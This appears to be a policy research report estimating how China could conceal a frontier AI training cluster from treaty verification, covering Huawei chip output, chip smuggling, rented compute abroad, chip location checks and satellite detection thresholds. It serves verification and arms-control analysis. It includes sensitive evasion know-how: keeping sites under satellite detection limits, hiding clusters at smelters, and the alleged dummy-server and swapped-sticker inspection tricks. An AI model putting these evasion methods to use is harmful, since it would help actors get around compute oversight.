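Published estimates of Huawei's output differ by far more chips than a hidden cluster would need. For 2025, the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips, while people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000, according to McGuire. Epoch's later estimate was 800,000. The gap of 600,000 between the lowest and highest estimates is 16 times the number of chips in the example run, though the lowest may leave out chips that used dies from TSMC in Taiwan. A 10% error in the 907,000 total would be more chips than two clusters of that size need.

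Foreign memory sales currently provide a partial check on the number of Ascends. Epoch based its 2026 estimate on the memory available to Huawei, including the stockpile, and foreign memory makers know roughly how much they sold to China before the ban. This check weakens as memory from CXMT and XMC replaces the stockpile. HBM controls reduce the number of Ascends, but they also make the remaining ones harder to count.

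The problem is less severe if China agrees to inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors could track every new AI chip because so few firms can make the parts. TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, three companies outside China make most HBM, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. An Ascend with SMIC dies and CXMT memory is made without TSMC, those three memory companies or ASML's most advanced machines. But SMIC and CXMT also have only a few large factories, and Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today. Inspectors inside the known factories could count future output.

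Inspectors would still have to reconstruct past production. If they arrived in 2027, they would depend on SMIC's and Huawei's own records for the chips made since 2024, which a state could alter to hide some of the chips. For Nvidia chips, investigators can also compare the records of buyers abroad, though these are incomplete too. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. (The figures are probably in H100-equivalents, Epoch's usual unit for totals.) Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were in China and the rest belonged to smaller or unknown owners elsewhere.

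### Smuggled Blackwells

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that about 452,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 193,500 to 1.35 million. For 2024, ChinaTalk uses a median of 140,000 chips from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. For 2025, it ran a simulation with 200,000 random combinations of plausible inputs, which gave a median of 312,000. That median was 30% higher than the earlier figure of 240,000 because of one case, in which prosecutors accused people at the server maker Super Micro of a scheme to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China.

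| Source of China's computing | H100-equivalents, median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The 11,592 Blackwells in the example run equal about 29,000 H100s, or 6% of the smuggled total. Many of the smuggled chips were older H100s and H200s, but if even a third of the computing power smuggled in 2025 came from Blackwells, China received about 42,000 of them that year, more than three times what the run needs. These would be scattered among many buyers, so a hidden project would have to gather enough of them or arrange its own shipments. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service a large smuggled cluster, so repairs could be difficult.

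Court cases document a smaller flow. Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, counts $974 million in chips across four US cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026, in which prosecutors charged eleven people. At $30,000 to $40,000 a chip, that is about 24,000 to 32,000 chips. In each case a front company bought the hardware from US suppliers, the paperwork named a buyer who never took delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia sent the hardware on to China.

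One of the buyers may have been the Chinese government. In October, US agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company, for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million of servers. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) quotes an FBI official alleging that Lui sold to the Chinese government. The other reported cases mostly concern commercial trade, but a government is the kind of buyer that could build a hidden cluster.

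The Super Micro case shows how smugglers can defeat an inspection. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at a buyer's site in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the team saw non-working dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. That December, Taiwanese broker Willy Sun and others allegedly used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the night before a Commerce Department inspection. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026, while Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw pleaded not guilty. If each server held eight Blackwell chips, 2,107 servers would hold nearly 17,000, more than enough for the example run.

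Taiwanese prosecutors have also charged nine people and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300, a newer Blackwell chip, entered China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on December 3, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He did not say how many. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, considers the quantity the most important question the hearings left open.

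For an operator choosing between the two supplies, smuggled Blackwells mean a smaller building but a risk that the purchase leads investigators to it. The earlier illustrative formula for detection by satellite allows a rough comparison. If r is the chance of finding the site with reference racks and c the chance with CloudMatrix, the total risks are equal when the chance of exposure through smuggling is

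s = 1 − (1 − c) ÷ (1 − r)

| Run in 100 days (FLOP) | Blackwell site found (r) | CloudMatrix site found (c) | Smuggling exposure that makes the risks equal (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 5% | 23% | 19% |
| 2.8 × 10^25 | 30% | 70% | 57% |
| 10^26 | 84% | 97% | 79% |

This assumes that buying Ascends never exposes the cluster. For the smallest run, Ascends would be safer if smuggling had more than a one-in-five chance of exposing the site. For the larger runs, smuggling would be safer unless it exposed the cluster more than half the time, which seems unlikely. In the US cases, investigators traced companies, brokers and shipments, usually after the chips had reached China. Tracing a smuggling route does not by itself reveal the building that houses the chips.

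### Licensed H200s

For the same computing power, a cluster of licensed H200s is smaller than one built from Ascends and larger than one built from smuggled Blackwells, and the amount of paperwork on its chips also falls between the two. The US government knows how many H200s it licensed and to whom, but the licence doesn't show outsiders which building the chips are in once they reach China.

The scale of sales matters more than the efficiency of each chip. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could otherwise produce until 2028 or 2029. The example run would need only 1% of them. Actual sales were far smaller and have now stopped. Based on the value of Nvidia's third-quarter sales, they totaled perhaps 80,000 chips. The run would need more than a third of those, which firms such as ByteDance and Tencent want for their own models.

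H200 sales could help a verifier if they replaced Ascends, which nobody abroad can count, but the evidence so far suggests that they don't. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) finds that the sales help Chinese firms train frontier models in the short term but do not appear to change China's push for domestic chips. If so, the H200s add to the Ascends, and firms could put H200s in their declared data centres to free Ascends for a hidden one. A verifier could then count the H200s accurately but would miss the hidden Ascends, which concern it more.

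Congress is close to restricting sales to China of chips newer than the H200. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Senate and House leaders have agreed to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, and the last committee chairman whose approval they needed gave it on December 3. One of the bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The US government could still license H200 sales case by case.

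### Rented computing abroad

Renting is the largest source of computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate, at about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, and also the least certain. Much of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia, including a cluster built for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. A Chinese developer that trains there has no cluster in China for satellites to find. The building abroad is in plain view, and the developer conceals only who uses it.

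Under the US rule of November 2026, a data centre needs a licence to provide Chinese companies with computing power above a set limit. The example run needs about 39 times that limit. To avoid needing a licence, a developer would have to spread the run over about 39 data centres that are not linked as one system, which would make ordinary training impractical. According to Morrison Foerster, the operator still needs a licence if the data centre starts serving Chinese customers only after it has bought its chips.

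The rule also creates records that a verifier could use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including indirect Chinese ownership. But it exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose videos or products for users. A company like ByteDance could legitimately need a very large number of chips under that exemption, and a verifier would have to check that none of those chips trained a frontier model.

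Ownership checks can fail when a company exists mainly on paper. Megaspeed, the Singapore-based supplier suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a new Singaporean entity. McGuire, citing the New York Times, notes that Megaspeed had no customers and ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. It later bought billions of dollars of chips, and exporters needed no licence because its paperwork listed it as Singaporean. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal do-not-sell list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers continued to supply it.

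A similar gap exists inside the United States, because export controls don't prohibit selling AI chips to Chinese-owned firms there. CBS News found that some of these firms leased or resold their chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use the rented chips together for large-scale training, because sending data over long distances causes delays. These delays are a good reason not to treat a million H100-equivalents spread across many countries as one cluster. They matter much less for a run inside one data centre, where the chips exchange data mainly with each other and the developer in China only sends instructions and receives results. The example run would fit in one moderate-sized building.

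Renting chips abroad makes a training run harder to hide, because the provider controls the machines, employs the staff and answers to a foreign government. The provider can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and a court could order it to hand over that information. A state that wanted secrecy would probably prefer a larger building at home to a smaller one abroad that someone else could shut down.

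### Location checks on exported chips

Location checks would require an exported chip, or the company responsible for it, to show where the chip is. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would require these checks for advanced US chips sent abroad. It was one of three chip bills that lawmakers were considering for the defence bill in November, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Congressional leaders have now approved three chip bills, and the Chip Security Act is probably one of them, since McGuire names the other two as the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment.

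The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism, and would let it choose among options that include on-site audits, company declarations and signals from the chip itself. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the audits need only be "periodic". If a buyer knows when the inspectors are coming, it has time to move chips or prepare dummies, as the alleged Super Micro scheme shows.

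The signal method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures the time until a signed reply arrives. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply within 5 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A server in Singapore would have to wait at least 26 milliseconds for a reply from a chip in Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres away. An operator can make the chip appear farther away by delaying the reply, but can make it appear closer only by stealing the secret key that signs the reply and using it on another machine.

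Nvidia's trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But according to Newsroom America, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private, though not in writing, that the company could do it.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends using signals, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious cases. Its researchers judge the cost feasible but not trivial. They think the checks would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warn that policymakers have paid too little attention to the checks' shortcomings. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists checks that regulators could introduce in about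 a year.

The checks would mostly show someone looking for a hidden cluster which chips had stopped replying, because an operator that wants to hide would disconnect its chips. If a million tracked chips were abroad and 1% of them stopped replying each year because of faults, moves or retirements, that would make 10,000 silent chips a year, almost as many as the example run needs. A group of chips that went silent at one buyer would stand out more. Inspectors would then know whom to question, but not where the chips had gone.

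Following up leads also takes staff, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the Bureau of Industry and Security's resources as extremely constrained. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* also points out that a chip's location does not identify its user. A chip in Singapore can pass every check while an intermediary rents it to a customer in China.

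Location checks would do nothing about Ascends. They would not help much with chips already smuggled into China, unless Nvidia could add the feature through software that those chips' operators had to install. If the checks worked well, new Blackwells would become harder to smuggle, so a hidden cluster would more often have to use Ascends and would need to be larger than one built from Blackwells.

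### What "Plan A" assumes about a covert project

Plan A, a 2026 scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, describes a future in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and trace their chips. In a branch where one side cheats, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. That is 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029, or around 0.5% of the half used for AI research. The forecasters expect a project with such a small share to progress slowly. They also think inspectors would very likely detect a project of that size, though they are less sure about this.

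The project's size on the ground depends on the efficiency of its chips.

| Chips in the covert project | IT power (MW) | Sites under 10 MW | At least one found, 5% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference racks | 398 | 40 | 87% |
| H100 or H200 servers | 640 | 64 | 96% |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 921 | 93 | 99% |

At this scale, inspectors would probably find at least one site regardless of which chips were used, if each site's risk of being found really were independent of the others'. But if a single mistake would expose either every site or none, the extra 53 Ascend sites would add little to the risk of detection.

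The forecasters' assumption that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips depends more on domestic production. Chinese firms had made about 904,000 H100-equivalents by ChinaTalk's count, and Huawei is adding roughly 880,000 in 2026, which brings the total to nearly 1.8 million. If China withheld a third of these from inspectors, it would have almost 600,000 hidden, more than the whole covert project in the scenario. That would be a very large share to keep from its own AI companies, which are short of chips. But China could do it without smuggled parts, and location checks would not reveal it.

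### Tight controls, tracked sales and cheap power

The main argument for tight controls is that they keep chips scarce. McGuire argues that Huawei cannot compensate for weaker chips by making more of them, because it cannot produce enough. Scarcity matters to a verifier because a state with fewer chips must divert a larger share of them to build a large hidden cluster. If China had ten million H100-equivalents, hiding 500,000 would take up 5% of its computing. With the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates were inside the country, it would take up 28%.

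Controls on equipment and memory help the verifier more clearly than controls on finished chips. If the US blocks the sale of an Nvidia chip, the buyer may turn to a Huawei Ascend, which nobody abroad can count, whereas blocking lithography machines or high-bandwidth memory reduces the number of Ascends Huawei makes. The MATCH Act would ban all exports to China of ASML's deep-ultraviolet immersion machines, which SMIC needs for its most advanced process. If the ban held, it would limit the growth of the uncounted supply without taking any recorded chips off the market.

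The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that supports the Chip Security Act, argues that location checks would let US firms sell more chips abroad without enabling large-scale diversion, and would reduce demand for Chinese alternatives. The argument is stronger for countries such as Malaysia or Brazil than for China. A buyer in Malaysia may choose Nvidia over Huawei if it can get a licence. But Beijing has told its firms to favour domestic chips even when Nvidia's were available, so selling location-tracked chips to China would probably not change the number of Huawei Ascend chips.

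Critics of both positions doubt that any control on chips will last. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint. Better algorithms matter especially for hidden clusters because they let a smaller cluster reach a given capability, so even a cluster of Ascends might fall below the satellite limit.

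Cheap power weakens the effect of chip controls on developers who aren't hiding their clusters. China generates at least as much electricity as the United States, according to McGuire. The extra electricity that CloudMatrix needs for the example run would cost about $4 million, while the 37,248 Ascends would cost $745 million at $20,000 per chip, the price Epoch AI assumes for the newer 950DT. A Chinese developer therefore has little reason to worry about the power ratio as long as the grid can supply the site.

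*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that China could put large clusters at aluminium smelters or in industrial parks near hydroelectric dams, where their electricity consumption would blend into normal use. A big smelter can draw several hundred megawatts. If its operator replaced part of its production with computers, the grid records might barely change, and the difference between a 23-megawatt cluster and a 54-megawatt one would be too small to notice. But the computers would need far more chillers or cooling towers than a smelter normally has, so satellite images would be a better way to find them than electricity data.

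## Is the size penalty growing or shrinking?

The size penalty is probably growing relative to Nvidia's newest systems. For training in FP8, Huawei's Atlas 950 needs up to 4.6 times as much power as the GB200 reference system, and the Atlas 950's successor could need about eight times as much as Nvidia's 2027 racks. But the cluster size needed to reach today's level of AI capability is shrinking, because training methods keep improving. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, as older estimates suggest, the 54-megawatt Huawei cluster from the example run would drop below 10 megawatts in about 18 months, even without better chips.

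### How much Rubin improves training

A rack of Rubin, Blackwell's successor, holds 72 GPUs, the same number as the reference system. NVIDIA rates the rack at 288 PFLOP/s in BF16, 1.6 times the reference rack's speed, and 1,260 PFLOP/s in FP8, 3.5 times the reference rack's speed. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows 227 kilowatts per rack. At that power, Rubin does 2.2 times as much FP8 work per watt as the reference system, but only 2% more BF16 work per watt.

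The power figure is uncertain. Hashrate Index lists 190 kilowatts for an economical mode and 230 for full power. If the chips kept their full speed at 190 kilowatts, the FP8 gain would be 2.7. Plans for whole sites differ even more. NVIDIA allows 2.5 kilowatts per GPU (40,000 Rubin GPUs in 100 megawatts), while Supermicro allows 4.3 kilowatts (1,152 GPUs in 5 megawatts).

Epoch AI repeats a much larger figure, Nvidia's claim that Rubin delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt. The figure appears to come from a test of running a finished model. The cloud company CoreWeave ran DeepSeek's R1 model on a pre-production Rubin rack and measured how much text it produced per megawatt. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) analyses the test in detail.

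Rubin's lead in that test depended on how fast each user received text. At up to 100 tokens per second per user, it produced about twice as much text per megawatt as the GB300, the later Blackwell system. The lead grew to about fourfold at 200 tokens per second and 5.4-fold at 300. But at 300 the GB300 was close to its top speed, and the GB200 could not run that fast.

Training runs through large batches of text with no user waiting for a reply, so arithmetic speed matters more than response time, and the twofold result is a better guide than 5.4. The same caution applies to the tenfold gain per watt in Koparkar (2026), *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, which comes from running AI agents. That test supports the rack's power figure, because 32 Rubin GPUs drew 100.9 kilowatts, which scales to 227 kilowatts for a full rack. The match is so exact that the 100.9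 may be a rating rather than a measurement.

Actual training tests show a smaller gain. MLPerf Training is an industry benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy. NVIDIA (2026) reports that Rubin was 1.4 to 2 times as fast per GPU as the GB300 on this benchmark, depending on the model. The largest gain was on DeepSeek-V3, which took 4.14 minutes to train on 1,024 Rubin GPUs and 8.03 minutes on 1,024 GB300s.

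These results compare speed per GPU, but each Rubin GPU uses 1.7 times as much power as a GB300 GPU, based on rack ratings of 227 and 132 kilowatts. Rubin's training speed per watt is therefore 0.8 to 1.2 times that of GB300, so its first training results suggest little or no energy saving. Either system may have used less than its rated power during the tests.

Better software will probably increase the gain. NVIDIA reports that newer software has reduced the time taken by three of the seven tests in unofficial reruns. It also projects that Rubin will train a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters on a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200 would need. At the racks' rated power, that would be 2.6 times as much work per watt, slightly more than the 2.2 times that the FP8 ratings imply.

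### Huawei's revised roadmap

Huawei published its chip plans in September 2025 and, a year later, moved some launches to earlier dates. Rotating chairman David Wang announced that the Ascend 960DT would launch in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). 董's *华为全联接大会* reports that the 960DT's new date is three quarters earlier than planned and the 960PR's is one quarter earlier.

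| Chip | FP8 (PFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth, 2025 plan (TB/s) | Launch, 2025 plan | Launch, 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT | 2 | 9.6 | Q4 2027 | Q1 2027 |
| Ascend 970 | 4 | 14.4 | Q4 2028 | 2028 |
| Ascend 980 | about 8 | – | – | 2029 |

The 2025 figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！* (李, 2026) confirms 2 PFLOP/s for the 960DT and reports that Huawei expects computing speed to double again with both the 970 and the 980.

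Huawei has brought its large systems forward by less than the chip itself. According to 董, it will sell an air-cooled version of its Ascend 960 machine in the third quarter of 2027 and a liquid-cooled version in the fourth, when the whole system was originally due. Huawei first planned to join 15,488 chips in the machine, but DoNews' *华为发布全球首个采用NPO的超节点* gives a maximum of 4,096, with 8 EFLOP/s in FP8.

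*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's target at a sevenfold performance gain over two generations, while Epoch AI's full report puts it at fourfold. The higher figure probably reflects the revised roadmap's emphasis on low-precision formats. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the 960PR will have twice the expected speed in FP4, a 4-bit format. The 960DT's FP8 speed has not changed, so a fourfold gain is the better assumption for FP8 training.

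A faster chip doesn't necessarily do more work per watt. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make Huawei's Ascend 960 on the same process as the 950, and the 970 on one that fits only 20% more transistors into the same area. Most of the extra speed would therefore have to come from larger dies, or more of them, which also use more power. Nvidia's Feynman chips, due in 2028, will use a 1.6-nanometre-class TSMC process and reportedly stack layers of logic. Huawei plans to start stacking logic in its Ascend chips in 2030.

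Huawei expects new optical parts in the Ascend 960 machine to save 550 kilowatts. That is about 134 watts per chip, or probably around 5% of the machine's total power.

### The power ratio in 2027 and 2028

Comparing future Ascends with Nvidia's newest racks, instead of the GB200, gives

future ratio = 4.6 × Nvidia's gain per watt ÷ Huawei's gain per watt

where both gains are measured from today's Atlas 950 and GB200. For 2027, the calculation uses the 2.2-fold gain from Rubin's FP8 rating. For 2028, it uses the rack that follows Rubin, which Andy Sun, who maintains a personal reference page on Nvidia hardware, lists at 5 EFLOP/s in FP8 and 600 kilowatts. That would be 3.4 times as much work per watt as the GB200.

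Huawei has not published how much power its future systems will draw, so the table shows results for three rates of improvement in work per watt per generation. The 25% rate is close to Nvidia's record in BF16, where its systems' work per watt rose about 3.3-fold from the A100 in 2020 to Rubin in 2026, or 22% a year. The 60% rate assumes that every Huawei generation improves as much as Nvidia's did from the H100 to Blackwell.

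| Year and systems | No gain per watt | 25% per generation | 60% per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026: Atlas 950 and GB200 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 2027: Ascend 960 and Rubin | 10.3 | 8.2 | 6.4 |
| 2028: Ascend 970 and Rubin's successor | 15.4 | 9.9 | 6.0 |

The ratio rises sharply in 2027 in every column, but after that it depends on Huawei's progress. If Feynman systems do twice as much FP8 work per watt as Rubin, the middle estimate for 2028 becomes 13. If the comparison were with the GB200 in every year, the middle estimate would instead fall from 4.6 to 3.7 and then 2.9.

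Rubin's early training results are the main reason to doubt the increase. If Rubin does no more training per watt than Blackwell, the middle estimate for 2027 is also 3.7, lower than today's ratio. The increase also depends on training in FP8. For BF16 training, switching from the GB200 to Rubin would raise CloudMatrix's ratio only from 2.3 to 2.4.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's lead will reach 17.5-fold by next year, but this compares performance per chip and doesn't directly measure power. It matches the ratio of Rubin's 17.5 PFLOP/s in FP8 to the Ascend 950's 1 PFLOP/s. A Rubin rack uses about 1.9 times as much power per GPU as the full Atlas 950 uses per 950DT, so Rubin's lead per watt would be about ninefold. Rubin's lead per chip over the 960DT is only 8.8-fold.

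Higher utilisation could offset part of the increase. According to 李, Huawei executive Yang Chaobin said the company's networking technology raises utilisation on a 100,000-chip cluster from 20% to 35%. With the reference system at 40%, that would reduce the correction for lower utilisation from 2.0 to 1.1. But published runs of mixture-of-experts models on much smaller Ascend clusters reached only 17–34%, so 35% on 100,000 chips would be a large improvement.

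The gap is smaller for generating text. Per unit of memory bandwidth, an Atlas 950 cabinet needs 2.4 times as much power as a Rubin rack, up from 1.6 times against the GB200. If the 960DT keeps its planned memory speed and does 25% more FP8 work per watt than the 950DT, it would need about 1.7 times as much power as Rubin for the same bandwidth.

The rack ratio has grown as well. Matching one Rubin rack in FP8 takes 27 Atlas 950 cabinets, compared with fewer than eight for a GB200 rack. Huawei's original design for the Ascend 960 would have cut the 27 cabinets to about nine, but the smaller machine it now plans may have a different density.

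Cooling could further increase the visible difference. Rubin can use coolant at 45°C, and Ibarra and colleagues note that a purpose-built site could therefore do without chillers. It would still need outdoor equipment to release its heat, but an analyst would have to recognise that equipment instead of the usual rows of chillers.

### When would the 54-megawatt run fit under 10 megawatts?

The example run uses 10^26 FLOP over 100 days and needs 54 megawatts on CloudMatrix. It would have to shrink 5.4-fold to fall below 10 megawatts, where satellites may no longer find the site reliably. Switching to the newer Atlas 950 would barely help if the higher estimate of its power is right, because the run would still need 53 megawatts in FP8.

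Better hardware alone would shrink the cluster slowly. If each generation did 25% more work per watt, the run would need 43 megawatts on the Ascend 960, 34 on the 970 and 27 on the 980, Huawei's chip for 2029. Even with gains of 60% per generation, it would still need 13 megawatts on the 980.

Better training methods have a much larger effect because they reduce the computation itself. The threefold yearly reduction that Scher and Thiergart cited in 2024 is now an old estimate, and the rate may have changed. If A is the yearly reduction in computation and H the yearly gain in work per watt, the time needed is

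years = ln(5.4) ÷ ln(A × H)

| Yearly reduction in computation | No hardware gain | 25% more work per watt a year | 60% more work per watt a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | never | 7.6 years | 3.6 years |
| Twofold | 2.4 years | 1.8 years | 1.5 years |
| Threefold | 1.5 years | 1.3 years | 1.1 years |
| Fivefold | 1.0 years | 0.9 years | 0.8 years |

The "no hardware gain" column applies to an operator that hid its chips early and cannot replace them. Even then, a threefold yearly reduction would bring the cluster under 10 megawatts in about 18 months. A cluster at 27% utilisation, which starts at 81 megawatts, would take about 23 months.

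The calculation assumes that Ascend users benefit from new methods as soon as everyone else. But a new model design can start on Ascends at a third of the utilisation it reaches after tuning, which would cancel a year's gain at the threefold rate. The estimate also fixes the schedule at 100 days, and an operator willing to take longer could get below 10 megawatts at an earlier date.

With Nvidia's newest chips, the run would need only 23 Rubin racks drawing 5.2 megawatts, assuming FP8 and 40% utilisation. At 10 megawatts, a Rubin cluster could complete 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, compared with 1.8 × 10^25 on Ascend-based CloudMatrix. 100-day runs between those sizes would therefore need more than 10 megawatts on CloudMatrix but not on Rubin. This range is roughly tenfold if the Rubin user gets the full benefit of FP8, up from 2.3-fold with GB200 racks and BF16.

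Improving methods make this advantage for inspectors temporary at any given level of capability. If both sides use the same methods and their hardware stays the same, the Ascend cluster remains above the detection limit longer than the Nvidia cluster by

extra time = ln(power ratio) ÷ ln(A)

If A is three, inspectors get about nine extra months at a ratio of 2.3 and nearly two extra years at a ratio of 8.2. The extra time grows slowly as the ratio rises, so even a large increase in the penalty would not keep such a run visible for many years.

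### Fixed limits and growing frontier runs

If a treaty limits training runs to a fixed number of FLOP, better training methods would not reduce the power needed to reach that limit. An Ascend cluster for a run of 10^26 FLOP would shrink only as the chips improve. But better methods would let a developer get more capability from the same run. If they became three times as efficient each year, then after two years 10^26 FLOP would achieve what takes 9 × 10^26 today.

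To keep capability from rising, negotiators would have to lower the limit to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP after two years. An Ascend cluster for a training run of that size would need less than 4 megawatts, well below the size that satellites reliably find. Negotiators would have to choose between a fixed limit, which stays easier to check by satellite but restrains capability less each year, and a falling limit, which soon requires other ways of finding violations.

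For frontier runs, the largest of their time, developers use better chips and methods to train more capable models instead of saving power. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's yearly output to grow about 2.1-fold a year, from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028. The last column of the next table assumes that frontier runs grow at the same rate from 10^27 FLOP. All columns assume 100-day runs on Ascend chips that do 25% more work per watt each year.

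| Years from now | Fixed run of 10^26 FLOP (MW) | Today's capability from that run (MW) | Frontier run (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 54 | 540 |
| 1 | 43 | 14 | 900 |
| 2 | 35 | 4 | 1,500 |
| 3 | 28 | 1 | 2,500 |

A developer using Ascend chips would need a more conspicuous site every year to keep up with the frontier. The same frontier training runs, done in FP8 on Nvidia's newest systems, would need about 52 megawatts today and 150 in two years, if the systems perform as rated. Chip supply might stop the Ascend developer first. The run in two years would take about 315,000 Ascend 970s, which would provide nearly two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI thinks Huawei could produce in 2028 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone.
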